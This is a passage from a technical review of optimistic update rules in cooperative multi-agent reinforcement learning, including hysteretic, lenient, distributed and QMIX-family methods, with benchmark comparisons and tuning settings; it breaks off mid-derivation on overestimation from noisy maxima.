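The 2012 pursuit tasks resemble the 2007 ones but give all predators the same reward. In the two-predator version, 20% of moves have an unintended result, a capture brings a reward of 10, and a collision or an unsupported attack brings a penalty of 50. After 10,000 training trials of 1,000 steps each, hysteretic and WoLF-PHC agents made about 40 captures per trial and distributed learners made about 25. Ordinary learners made the fewest, and their policies kept changing.

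The methods rank differently by penalties. Over the last 1,000 exploration-free trials, ordinary learners incurred 2,325 penalties, hysteretic learners 3,333, WoLF-PHC 3,738 and distributed learners 6,109. At 50 points per penalty, the distributed learners lost about 305 points per trial and earned only 250 from captures, a net loss that capture counts alone would not show. Hysteretic learners came out about 230 points ahead. Ordinary learners needed only seven captures per trial to beat the distributed team on total reward.

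The four-predator task has no penalties, but the predators again see only roughly where the others are. Distributed learners never coordinated. Ordinary learners made their first captures after more than 5,000 trials and then improved quickly, while hysteretic learners started at about the same time but improved slowly. This reverses the 2007 result, in which hysteretic learners did well and ordinary ones learned nothing useful. One likely reason is that, without penalties, there is less for optimistic updates to discount. WoLF-PHC had the highest average, but three of its five runs reached about 100 captures and the other two reached none. Five runs are too few to rank methods that vary this much.

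On the actuator surface, agents had to move an object to a goal worth 10 and keep it away from two edges that carried a penalty of 50 per touch. Distributed learners failed again. After 300 trials, ordinary learners took about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with three for the best policy without noise, and the object still touched an edge about four times per trial, for a return of roughly −190. Hysteretic learners took a similar number of steps but avoided the edges less well. Matignon and colleagues call the results satisfying and argue that team size matters less than how many agents interact at once. The results show that independent learners can make progress in a team of 270, but none of the learned policies was close to good.

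### Why the studies disagree

The exploration schedule alone can determine the outcome of a comparison. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on the two-agent penalty game, with a penalty of −100, at several cooling rates. The runs in this table all started at a temperature of 5,000 and lasted 3,000 rounds.

| Temperature drop per round | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 62% |
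| 0.5% | 84% |
| 0.3% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 73% |

At the slowest rate, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the agents have not finished settling. The 2007 experiments used the 1% schedule, under which ordinary Q-learning scored 64% and hysteretic Q-learning 99.8%. Most of that gap closes when the ordinary learner's temperature falls more slowly, so in this game optimism mainly makes a poor schedule less harmful. Optimism helps more in the climbing game, since ordinary learners stayed below 20% in both studies even after tuning.

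Different run lengths favour different methods. The 2012 trials of the climbing games lasted 1,000 to 5,000 rounds, depending on the method. In 2016, Wei and Luke ran every method for 15,000 rounds, as many as the slowest one needed, and they acknowledge that this often helped LMRL2. With the setting they chose for the deterministic climbing game, LMRL2 would still ignore nearly all bad outcomes after 3,000 rounds, the trial length for most methods in 2012. Neither study measured the reward lost during training, which matters if the agents learn on real equipment.

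The games may also differ. If Matignon's group reused the payoffs from its earlier paper for the fully stochastic climbing game, its agents faced a harder game in 2012.

Each team also tested its own methods. Matignon's group devised hysteretic Q-learning, recursive FMQ and SOoN, and Luke's group devised lenient learning. Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning because they considered it too hard to tune. Wei and Luke call LMRL2 easy to tune because they never changed more than one parameter per game, although that parameter ranged from 1 to 10 million.

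In a doctoral thesis, Palmer reran five of the methods on the one-state games, with 1,000 runs per setting. LMRL2 again reached about 90% in the fully stochastic climbing game, but the settings that worked best there did worse in the other versions. The best compromise settings solved the deterministic version 99% of the time, the partially stochastic one 100% and the fully stochastic one 70%. For someone who cannot tune on the task itself, 70% is a better guide to LMRL2's performance in the fully stochastic game than 90%.

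Other results did not replicate as well. With the settings that Wei and Luke chose for SOoN in the fully stochastic game, Palmer got 37% instead of 87%, and Palmer's best result was 65%. Palmer ran recursive FMQ, the one-state form of SOoN, so a difference in implementation may explain the gap. Ordinary Q-learning with Wei and Luke's settings for the penalty game matched their 99.97% at a penalty of −10 but dropped to zero at −100. Palmer was also promoting a two-stage variant of lenient learning in which agents use the same random numbers to decide when to accept bad outcomes. It reached 100% in the fully stochastic game with suitable settings.

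### Matching a rule to a task

All agents should normally use the same rule. Wei and Luke paired an LMRL2 agent with agents that used other methods. In the deterministic climbing game, LMRL2 and hysteretic Q-learning each succeed almost every time when both agents use the same method, but a mixed pair succeeded in 7 of 10,000 runs. Pairing LMRL2 with distributed Q-learning worked in 99% of runs of the deterministic game but in fewer than 1% of runs of either stochastic version. The partners used their default settings, and retuning them might have helped.

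Ordinary Q-learning with a slow cooling schedule is also worth running as a control on any task. It takes little effort, and it did better than at least one optimistic method in RO 3, Gradient 2, Common Interest, the four-predator task and on the actuator surface.

The table separates what the trials measured from what is inferred from them or from the way the rules work.

| Task | Rule to try first | Measured | Inferred |
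|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards and transitions | Distributed, with its policy rule | 100% in the climbing game and in Boutilier's game with a penalty of −100 | Works in other deterministic tasks small enough to explore fully |
| Several best joint actions, fixed rewards, one state | Distributed, or ordinary with slow cooling | 100% and 97% in the penalty game at −100 | Ordinary learners need a new schedule when the penalty changes |
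| One state, some random payoffs | Recursive FMQ | 100% in the partially stochastic climbing game | Fails if the best payoff never recurs exactly |
| One state, all payoffs random | LMRL2 with long training | 90% when tuned, 70% at a compromise setting | Too slow if training rounds are expensive |
| Several states, random transitions, no large penalties | LMRL2, with ordinary as the control | 73% against 53% in RO 3 | The same order in teams of more than two |
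| Several states, random moves, costly clashes | Hysteretic with a ratio of 10 or less | Joint most captures in two-predator pursuit, at a ratio of 10 | A lower ratio suits noisier rewards |
| Many agents, few interacting at once, some noise | Ordinary, then hysteretic | Similar speed on the surface, with fewer edge penalties for ordinary | Longer training or milder penalties would improve both |
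| Random rewards and severe penalties together | None of these rules alone | At best 39% in Boutilier's game | Let agents communicate, or agree on a procedure before training |
| A teammate with a fixed policy | Ordinary | Not tested in either study | The average is the right value when the partner will not adapt |

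## Using optimistic updates with deep networks

A table of values works only when an agent meets the same states repeatedly. An agent that observes camera images, or a grid drawn as a 16 × 16 picture, may meet too many different states to revisit each one often. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a value for each action. Researchers adapted the hysteretic, lenient and maximum-based rules to these networks between 2017 and 2022, and a version for policy-gradient methods followed in 2024.

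### Shared weights and old experience

A network's values share weights, so an update that raises one value also shifts others. Some values end up too high, and a rule that never lowers a value cannot correct them, as the one-weight example for distributed Q-learning showed. The estimates also fluctuate during training. An agent that keeps the maximum keeps the peak of these fluctuations, and its backups pass the error on to earlier states. If every backup adds an error of $e$, the total can reach $e/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.1 per backup can grow to 2 with a discount factor of 0.95 and to 10 with 0.99.

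Old experience causes a separate problem. Deep Q-learners usually store transitions in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. Each stored transition reflects how the teammates behaved at the time. Suppose the row agent's partner in the climbing game has settled on a and explores with ε = 0.1. Action a now earns 9.3 on average and c earns 0.2. But if 60% of the stored plays date from when the partner chose at random, average backups produce estimates of −0.1 for a and 1.1 for c, so the agent still prefers c.

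A large memory can keep such data for a long time. Palmer and Bloembergen (2018), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a memory of 250,000 transitions for a task that trained agents finish in about 36 steps. At that pace, replacing everything in the memory would take roughly 6,900 episodes, which is longer than the whole training run of 5,000. The memory could not be much smaller, because untrained agents often need thousands of steps to earn a single reward.

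### Hysteretic networks

A network trains on a batch of samples at once, so a hysteretic network usually keeps one learning rate and gives the samples different weights in the loss:

$$L = \sum_j w_j\,\delta_j^2, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta_j \ge 0\\ 1/k & \text{if } \delta_j < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the target minus the current estimate for sample $j$, and $k$ is the optimism ratio, as before.

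In *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017) combined hysteretic updates with a recurrent network, which summarises an agent's past observations and actions when the current observation doesn't reveal the full state. They chose hysteretic updates over distributed Q-learning because hysteretic updates let overestimated values fall again.

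Omidshafiei and colleagues' simplest test had two agents and one target, on grids from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8. The baseline was the same recurrent network with ordinary updates. They concluded that the hysteretic version suited such tasks and the ordinary one did not. At each training epoch, they ran 50 episodes from random starting positions and plotted the return next to the value the network had predicted for the same starting states and actions. This comparison shows directly whether the network overestimates values. However, the 50 episodes measure how well a team plays at that point in training, not how much results vary between training runs.

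### Lenient networks

Replay creates a difficulty for lenient learning that a table does not have. A low reward that an agent ignored early on can come up again much later, when the agent is no longer lenient. Palmer and Bloembergen therefore store the lenience that applied at the time with each transition:

$$\ell = 1 - e^{-K\,T(\phi(s),a)}$$

When the agent later samples the transition and the target is below its current estimate, it skips the sample with probability $\ell$. The temperature $T$ starts at 1, so with $K$ set to 1, 2 or 3, the agent initially accepts 37%, 14% or 5% of lower targets, for an optimism ratio of 2.7, 7.4 or 20. Palmer and Bloembergen first used lenience to decide which transitions entered the memory, but this worked poorly.

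The method still needs a table to store the temperatures. The function $\phi$ turns each observation into a short code, and observations with the same code share a temperature. For clean images, an exact hash was enough. For noisy images, Palmer and Bloembergen trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and computed the code from the compressed version.

They also changed the cooling. Mixing in the next state's temperature, as LMRL2 does, failed to protect difficult stretches of the task, where untrained agents try the same few actions thousands of times. In the new schedule, agents cool their actions only after an episode ends. With the default settings, the temperature of an action taken $n$ steps before the end is multiplied by

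$$e^{-0.01 \times 0.95^{n}},$$

so the final action cools by 1% per episode and an action 50 steps earlier by only 0.08%. A ceiling on all temperatures also falls by 0.1% per episode, which eventually cools even rarely visited states. If the agents run out of time, only the ceiling applies. Agents can also explore according to temperature, by choosing a random action with probability $\bar T(s)^{\xi}$, where $\bar T(s)$ is the average temperature in the current state.

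### The object-transport task

In the task that Palmer and Bloembergen used, two agents must leave a room one at a time, stand on either side of an item, and carry it to a drop zone. The item moves only when both agents choose the same direction. Each agent has five actions, so two agents choosing at random pick the same action 20% of the time. The agents receive a reward only on delivery, and the shortest solution takes 33 steps.

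Palmer and Bloembergen ran each learner with fixed rewards 30 times for 5,000 episodes. The table gives the average steps per episode over the last 100 episodes. A dash marks a setting without a published figure.

| Learner | Optimism ratio | Original layout | Narrow passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, decreases weighted 0.5 | 2 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Hysteretic, 0.6 | 1.67 | 36.1 | 704.9 |
| Hysteretic, 0.7 | 1.43 | 36.8 | – |
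| Hysteretic, 0.8 | 1.25 | 528.9 | – |
| Lenient, next state's temperature mixed in | Falls over time | 36.9 | 376.2 |
| Lenient, new cooling schedule | Falls over time | 36.8 | 45.7 |

The ordinary deep Q-network failed to coordinate in many runs, even in the original layout. Hysteretic networks needed more optimism for the narrow passages, where the agents have to coordinate more precisely. At a ratio of 2, they matched the best lenient network with about a quarter fewer training steps, so lenience brought no benefit here to justify its extra settings.

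The learners ranked differently when rewards were random. In this version, one drop zone always gives a reward of 0.8. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and a reward of 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. Palmer and Bloembergen ran each learner 40 times for 5,000 episodes and counted the runs in which the agents learned to use the zone with the higher average reward.

| Learner | Runs that learned the better zone |
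|---|---|
| Hysteretic, ratio 1.43 | 42.5% |
| Scheduled hysteretic | 77.5% |
| Lenient, ε-greedy exploration | 75% |
| Lenient, temperature-based exploration, best settings | 100% |

The expectile formula helps explain the hysteretic failure. Leaving aside the distance to each zone, the value of the random zone settles at

$$\frac{0.6k + 0.16}{0.6k + 0.4},$$

which exceeds 0.8 once $k$ is above 1.33. At a ratio of 1.43 it is 0.809, so the agents slightly prefer the wrong zone. Yet at 1.25 they already had trouble coordinating in the version with fixed rewards. That leaves at best a narrow range in which one constant ratio could meet both needs.

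Scheduled hysteretic learning varies the ratio within an episode. Decreases get a weight of 0.9 at the last step, and the weight shrinks by 1% for each earlier step, down to 0.4. The ratio at delivery is therefore 1.11, which gives the random zone a value of 0.775, below that of the safe zone. The success rate rose to 93% when Palmer and Bloembergen added a narrow passage just before the drop zones. They suspect that without the passage, the agents effectively chose a zone when they picked up the item, while their updates were still strongly optimistic.

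The 100% success rate for lenient learning should be treated with some caution. Palmer and Bloembergen tried 27 combinations of three lenience settings, with 40 runs each, and then slowed the fall of the temperature ceiling for one of the best, but they tested the constant hysteretic rule at only one ratio. The combinations with little lenience and little exploration did worst. With noisy images, lenient agents that used the exact hash chose the wrong zone, because nearly every image got a new code and only the ceiling cooled the temperatures. When the agents used the autoencoder instead, 97.5% of runs succeeded. In preliminary trials with prioritised replay, which samples some transitions more often than others, the lenient agents always learned the wrong zone.

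In *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) retested three of these networks with the original settings. They added small penalties for standing still and for hitting obstacles, and ran each network 30 times for 1,000 episodes on four reward schemes. The table gives the share of all training episodes in which the agents delivered to the better zone.

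| Better zone | Other zone | Ordinary | Scheduled hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 1 (60%) or 0.4 | 21% | 10% | 33% |
| Always 0.8 | 7 (10%) or 0.06 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 4 (80%) or 0 | Always 3 | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| 32 (10%) or 0 | Always 3 | 4% | 2% | 2% |

These figures are not comparable with the success rates above because they include early episodes, when exploration is high. An exploration rate that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% per episode is still 37% after 1,000 episodes. The figures do show how slowly the networks learn.

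These results also fit the idea that optimism favours whichever zone is riskier. In the third scheme the risky zone is the better one, and both optimistic networks did better than the ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own learner, which estimates values by recalling past outcomes. Adding hysteretic updates cut its share of correct deliveries from 80% to 16% in the first scheme and raised it from 48% to 64% in the third, although results in the third varied widely between runs.

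### Discarding episodes that end in a clash

Hysteretic and lenient networks both treat a low return the same way whether a clash or bad luck caused it. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two by giving each action a range of acceptable returns. After an episode with return $R$ in which the agent took action $u$, it stores the episode only if

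$$R \ge \max\left(r_u^{\min},\; \bar R_u - \mathrm{SD}_u\right),$$

where $\bar R_u$ and $\mathrm{SD}_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent returns for that action. The limit $r_u^{\min}$ starts at the best return seen for the action and gradually falls, but only after episodes that come close to that best return. A run of clashes therefore cannot lower it. The network then trains on the stored episodes with ordinary updates, so it can average over bad luck without including the clashes.

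This works only if the lowest reward for a coordinated outcome is higher than the penalty for a clash. If a coordinated outcome can give a reward of zero, the lower limit must also be able to reach zero. Multiplying a positive limit by the published decay rate of 0.995 never brings it to zero, so an implementation that did only this would never accept that reward.

The test task turns the climbing game into a firefighting game. Two agents each pick one of three pieces of equipment, which they cannot change later, and then meet at a fire. They receive a reward of 0.8 if both bring explosive devices (action a) and −1 if one brings an explosive and the other an extinguisher (action b). Two extinguishers give 0.6. In the partially stochastic version, they instead give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agents see each other choose in one layout and choose in separate rooms in the other.

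Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times per setting. Runs lasted 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 for lenient networks and for tests with moving obstacles. With fixed rewards, hysteretic networks at a ratio of 2 moved towards the best equipment, while those at 1.11 settled on the safe fire blanket (action c) when the agents chose in separate rooms. With random rewards, the networks at a ratio of 2 chose inferior equipment more often. Lenient networks performed well with random rewards when the agents could see each other, but performed poorly in separate rooms when every payoff was random or when moving obstacles added noise. The new method mostly reached the best pair in every setting, though a few runs did less well in separate rooms with fully random payoffs.

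The lenient networks struggled partly because the game has at least 16 million state-action pairs, and lenience has to fade in the ones that matter. The agents still had not converged after 10,000 episodes, but faster cooling made them vulnerable to long spells of clashes. The new method avoids this problem by keeping only three ranges, one for each piece of equipment. However, the designer has to specify in advance which choice defines an episode, which is easy for equipment but much harder for a task without one decisive choice.

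### Remembering maxima that fade

*Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022), a master's thesis, came closer to distributed Q-learning. Each agent keeps a dictionary of the highest target seen for each action in each group of similar states, and the network trains towards that stored target. A bad outcome therefore still produces a training step, but towards the highest target seen so far.

To stop errors from building up, the agent shrinks the part of a stored target that comes from the next state's estimated value, $q$, after each training step that uses it:

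$$q \leftarrow d\,q - (1-d)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the highest target in that step. With $d = 0.8$ and $x = 10$, a stored estimate of 10 falls to 6, then 2.8, then 0.24. A correct value soon returns as the agent sees good outcomes again, while a chance overestimate disappears.

Dam tested this on a hunting game in which two hunters receive 10 if they catch the prey together and −10 if one tries alone. On a 3 × 3 grid, the method came close to the best possible return, while ordinary independent learners never learned to cooperate. The method was unstable with $d$ at 0.95 or above and most stable around 0.8.

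Another test removed the penalty, which left little need for optimism. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary learners found a good policy and kept it, while maximum-based learners started well but then got worse. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 or updating the target network (the slowly changing copy that supplies next-state values) more gradually stabilized the maximum-based learners. Even a fading maximum can therefore hurt performance when there is no coordination problem.

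The dictionary also scaled poorly when every arrangement of hunters and prey had its own entry. On a 6 × 6 grid with 21,420 arrangements, the method did no better than ordinary learning in the time allowed. Four hunters learned to cooperate on 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 grids once the method grouped states by what lay within two steps of the agent and used stored maxima only where a joint catch was possible. But restricting the maxima this way requires the designer to specify exactly where coordination matters, which is part of the problem to be solved.

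### Optimism in the policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly. They use its advantage, the amount by which the outcome beats the expected return in that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, shrink the negative advantages:

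$$A' = \max(\eta A,\, A), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

With $\eta = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\eta = 0$, the paper's main setting, the agent ignores negative advantages. The expected return is still an ordinary average over the team's current behavior, so the optimism does not feed back into the value estimates as it does in Q-learning.

They added the rule to MAPPO, a widely used method that trains each agent's policy using a value function for the whole team, and kept MAPPO's other settings. Over 25 rounds of the climbing game, the optimistic agents earned 275, or 11 per round. MAPPO earned 175, the total reward for choosing (b, b) in every round. In the penalty game with penalties from −25 to −100, the optimistic agents earned 250 and MAPPO earned 50. Two methods designed to improve exploration did no better than MAPPO in either game.

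Optimism beat the strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tasks included simulated robots with several controllers and the cooking game Overcooked, and the plots for the robot tasks average five random seeds. Zhao and colleagues also report large leads over FACMAC, an earlier method that they class as optimistic, such as 6,983 against 3,483 on a running robot with six controllers. Because FACMAC differs in the whole algorithm as well as the optimism, the comparison with MAPPO is better evidence for the rule itself.

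Returns on the running robot task rose steadily as $\eta$ fell from 0.8 to 0. On one Overcooked layout, $\eta = 0.8$ worked as well as 0, so a little optimism was enough. Ignoring negative advantages discards data, and the optimistic agents learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks.

Hysteretic Q-networks did poorly on Overcooked. In the two layouts that Zhao and colleagues examined, more optimism led to higher Q-values, and the most optimistic setting had the worst returns.

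They proved that an optimal policy remains a fixed point under the new rule, but not that agents will reach it, and they left random rewards to future work. The partially stochastic climbing game shows how random rewards can mislead the agents. Suppose a team expects 11 from (a, a) and tries (b, b), which gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The advantage is then 3 or −11, so ordinary updates discourage b on average. With $\eta$ below 0.27, the updates encourage b, even though the average reward for (b, b) is only 7.

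### Use since then

Hysteretic updating is still used mainly as a baseline and a teaching example. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) describes the hysteretic recurrent network as a representative decentralised method. Comparisons published in 2024 and 2025, such as *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still included hysteretic learners, and Amato's 2026 introduction covers the update rule. These sources show that the method is used in research, but not that it is used in deployed systems. According to Zhao and colleagues, policy-gradient methods usually outperform optimistic Q-networks on common benchmarks.

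### Settings and warning signs

The published settings below are starting points. The last column is partly inferred from the calculations above.

| Method | Setting that worked | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic network | Decreases weighted 0.5 | Raise towards 0.9 near the end of the episode if the final reward is random |
| Lenient network | $K = 3$, $\xi = 0.25$, ceiling falling by 0.05% per episode | Cool faster if rewards are fixed and training time is short |
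| Negative update intervals | 100 stored episodes per action | Avoid if bad luck can pay as little as a clash |
| Fading maxima | $d = 0.8$, discount factor 0.95 | Lower either one if values keep rising |
| Optimistic policy gradient | $\eta = 0$ | Raise it if rewards are random |

Palmer's group used a learning rate of 0.0001, a discount factor of 0.95 and a target network updated every 5,000 steps in its two studies of hysteretic and lenient learning. Under ε-greedy exploration, ε started at 1 and fell by 0.1% per episode to a minimum of 0.05. This takes about 3,000 episodes, so a shorter run needs a faster schedule.

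A Q-value above the highest possible return is the clearest sign of overestimation. In Palmer and Bloembergen's version of the object-transport task, no delivery earns a reward above 1, so any Q-value above 1 is too high. If the highest return is unknown, a designer can compare predicted with realised returns, as described earlier. If the predictions keep rising while the realised returns fall, the agents need less optimism. If predicted and realised returns agree but the team keeps choosing a safe, inferior outcome, the agents may need more optimism.

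For lenient networks, it helps to log the temperatures separately for each part of the task. Palmer and Bloembergen did this and found that the difficult areas had cooled within the first 100 episodes, long before the agents had learned to get through them. With negative update intervals, it helps to log the share of episodes that fall outside each action's range and are rejected. If nearly all of an action's episodes are rejected, its lower limit may be too high, or the teammates may almost never choose the matching action.

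Every setting needs several training runs. With random rewards, the hysteretic network found the better drop zone in only 17 of 40 runs, so someone who ran it once and saw it succeed could easily have concluded that the method worked.

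## Optimism and overestimation when training is centralised

Most of the learners described so far could not see their teammates' actions, even during training. A team that trains in a simulator doesn't need this limit, because the training program can read the full state and every agent's action. The agents have to rely solely on their own observations only after training. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

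A single network could value every joint action, as a central controller does. But ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions to compare, and the best of them can depend on information that no single agent has. A factored value function avoids both problems by building the team value from one value function per agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the agents' values. QMIX, which *QMIX* (2018) introduced, allows any function that does not fall when one agent's value rises:

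$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) = f_s\big(Q_1(s,a_1),\dots,Q_n(s,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

As Amato explains, if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action also has the highest team value. The ten agents above therefore need to compare only 50 values in total. A small mixing network computes $f_s$. Its weights come from other networks, called hypernetworks, which take the state as input and output absolute values so that no weight is negative. The agents need the mixing network only during training.

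Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that QMIX beat VDN and independent Q-learning on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit.

### How the restriction undervalues the best joint action

QMIX's condition gives each agent one ranking of its actions, whatever its teammates do. In the climbing game, the row agent should prefer a to b if its partner plays a, and b to a if its partner plays b. No function that meets the condition can represent both preferences, so training produces the values with the smallest squared error among those the condition allows.

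With VDN and uniformly random play, the best fit ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff over the partner's actions, so both agents prefer c, as independent averaging learners do. QMIX can fit the payoff table more closely. When all nine joint actions are equally common in the data, its best fit is as follows.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 4.25 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
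| Row plays b | −17.67 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
| Row plays c | 4.25 | 0 | **5** |

The team still plays (c, c). The squared errors total 997, compared with 1,460 for the best fit that ranks (a, a) first, because that fit must assign both −30 outcomes values at least as high as that of (b, b). More data in the same proportions would not change this.

Different proportions of joint actions in the replay memory might change the fit, because each joint action counts in the error as often as it occurs there. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) discuss a simpler table in which (a, a) gives 8, a mismatch between a and another action gives −12, and everything else gives 0. They say QMIX would return a fit that values (a, a) at −12, which has a squared error of 400. But a fit with 8 for (a, a) and −6 everywhere else has an error of only 288 and also meets QMIX's monotonicity condition,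 so QMIX can represent the right choice here.

Training may still miss it. In experiments with this table, *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that QMIX learned values of −7.76 for (a, a) and the mismatches, and values near 0 for the rest. These values are close to the best fit that ranks action a last, which has an error of 320. This fit has a smaller error than the one that ranks a first if each agent plays action a less than about 31.6% of the time. Agents that play uniformly at random choose a 33.3% of the time, barely above that limit, and agents that have settled on b and explore with ε = 0.1 choose a only 3.3% of the time.

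### Giving less weight to low targets

Weighted QMIX changes how much each error counts. For a sample with target $y$, the loss is

$$w(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big(y - Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})\big)^2,$$

where the weight is 1 if the target is above the current estimate and a smaller number $w$ if it is below. Hysteretic networks weight their errors in the same way, with an optimism ratio of $k = 1/w$. However, a hysteretic learner applies the weights to all the results of its own action, whereas Weighted QMIX applies them to the value of a known joint action.

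Weighted QMIX also trains a second network, $\hat Q$, which can represent any table of joint values and uses ordinary errors. It supplies the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',\mathbf{a}^*), \qquad \mathbf{a}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{a}').$$

The restricted network selects the next joint action and the unrestricted one evaluates it. The inflated values in $Q_{tot}$ therefore do not build up over many steps the way inflated values do in hysteretic Q-learning.

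Random rewards can still make the weighting cause overestimation. In the theoretical version, the weight depends on whether $Q_{tot}$ is below the joint action's average return, but the practical version compares $Q_{tot}$ with a single sampled target. In the partially stochastic climbing game, where (b, b) gives 14 or 0, a separately fitted value for (b, b) would settle at $14/(1+w)$. This exceeds the 11 for (a, a) once $w$ is below about 0.27, even though the training program records which joint action produced each reward.

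Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that a small enough $w$ makes the fit choose the best joint action for any table of values. The climbing game appears to be a counterexample. With $w = 0.01$, the best fit has a total weighted error of 17.8 and assigns about 10.5 to each of (a, a), (b, a) and (c, a). The row agent ranks b highest and the column agent ranks a highest, so they would play (b, a) and receive −30. A fit with (a, a) alone at the top has to overvalue both −30 outcomes, so its weighted error is at least 26.8. Their other scheme, central weighting, gives full weight only to the joint action that seems best. It has the same difficulty in this game, where a fit that leads the agents to (c, c) always has a smaller error than one that leads them to (a, a).

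Trained networks do better on easier payoff tables. Both schemes found the best joint action in the table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, and in a harder version with 4 in place of the 8. The weight needs tuning for each task, and the 2025 experiments used 0.01 for these tables and 0.5 for StarCraft, which correspond to optimism ratios of 100 and 2.

### Changing which joint actions the team tries

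Optimistic ε-greedy exploration changes the data the agents collect and leaves the main network's errors unweighted. Each agent has a second network that estimates the best return its action could bring. The sum of the agents' estimates moves towards targets above it and hardly moves towards targets below it. With probability ε, an agent explores by sampling an action according to these optimistic estimates instead of uniformly. After training, the agents use only their ordinary values.

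The method changes the targets, because it adds an unrestricted network like the one in Weighted QMIX. Comparing it with plain QMIX therefore tests two changes at once. Comparing it with Weighted QMIX is fairer, since both have such a network.

In the table with payoffs 8, −12 and 0, QMIX with optimistic exploration valued (a, a) at 7.8 and every other joint action at about −6.4, close to the better of the two fits. VDN also learned 7.8 for (a, a), but it valued (b, b) at −8.2, although its actual payoff is 0. The exploration made the most important value accurate but made the others less accurate.

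The harder test was a hunting game in which two predators must attack together to earn 10, and a lone attack carries a penalty. At a penalty of 4, QMIX with uniform exploration learned never to attack and ended with a return of zero. Adding noise to the values or a bonus for surprising outcomes gave the same result. QMIX with optimistic exploration learned to attack jointly, and so did Weighted QMIX, but more slowly. On six StarCraft maps, QMIX with optimistic exploration won at least as often as Weighted QMIX. For all agents in the StarCraft tests, ε took a million steps to reach its minimum, a long schedule on which plain QMIX does poorly.

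The optimistic estimates can be unstable early in training, so the method starts with nearly uniform exploration and relies on the estimates more as they improve. Random rewards remain a problem for the search because the optimistic networks learn the highest return that chance produces. The ordinary values average over returns, so they can still correct the final choice.

### Keeping track of the second-best joint action

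A team that concentrates on one joint action can be unprepared if another turns out to be better. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a table in which the three matching pairs gave rewards of 8, 7 and 6. After training, they changed the rewards to 6, 7 and 8. QMIX failed on both tables. Weighted QMIX found the first optimum but did not move to the new one.

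Much of the difficulty comes from exploration. Agents that have settled on (a, a) and explore uniformly with ε = 0.05 play (c, c) about once in 3,600 rounds. In longer tasks this matters even if the rewards stay fixed, because the action that appears best changes as the agents improve. In a battle between six ranged units and eight melee units, agents first learned to keep moving to survive and only later found that attacking brought higher rewards.

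S2Q, a method from Jo and colleagues, trains several factored value functions in sequence. The first learns the best joint action. The second learns from the same targets but lowers the target for the joint action that the first found, so that a different one has the highest value. The third does the same for the joint actions found by the first two. During training, the team chooses which function to follow using a softmax over the values of their joint actions in $\hat Q$, so it usually follows the one with the highest value. With values of 8, 7 and 6 and a temperature of 1, it would follow them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

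All agents must follow the same function at the same time, or they would combine parts of different joint actions. S2Q therefore lets them share information during training. In the standard version, trained agents follow only the first function and do not communicate. The table shows average win rates over six difficult StarCraft maps, with five runs each.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
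| S2Q | 73.4% |
| With exact instead of estimated probabilities for choosing a function | 77.5% |
| Without the unrestricted network and its weighting | 70.6% |
| Always follows the first function | 55.2% |
| Each agent chooses a function independently | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Most of the gain comes from trying the alternatives together. Performance drops by 18 percentage points when the agents learn about the alternatives without acting on them, but by only about three when the optimistic weighting is removed. The best weight for low targets was 0.9, an optimism ratio of only 1.1, and win rates were lower at 0.5 and 0.25.

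The extra functions moderately increase training time and memory use. On a map with ten units against twelve, training with three functions took 8% more time per million steps than QMIX and used 13% more memory. The team reached a 50% win rate after 1.28 million steps, compared with 2.16 million for QMIX. A fourth function made learning less stable. Teams that must also train without communicating can't use the method because it requires them to share information.

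### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

All of these remedies raise values that are too low. But taking the maximum of noisy estimates makes values too high, even when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

Suppose an agent has $m$ actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly between $-e$ and $e$. On average, the $m$ errors divide this interval into $m + 1$ equal gaps, so the highest lies one gap below the top:

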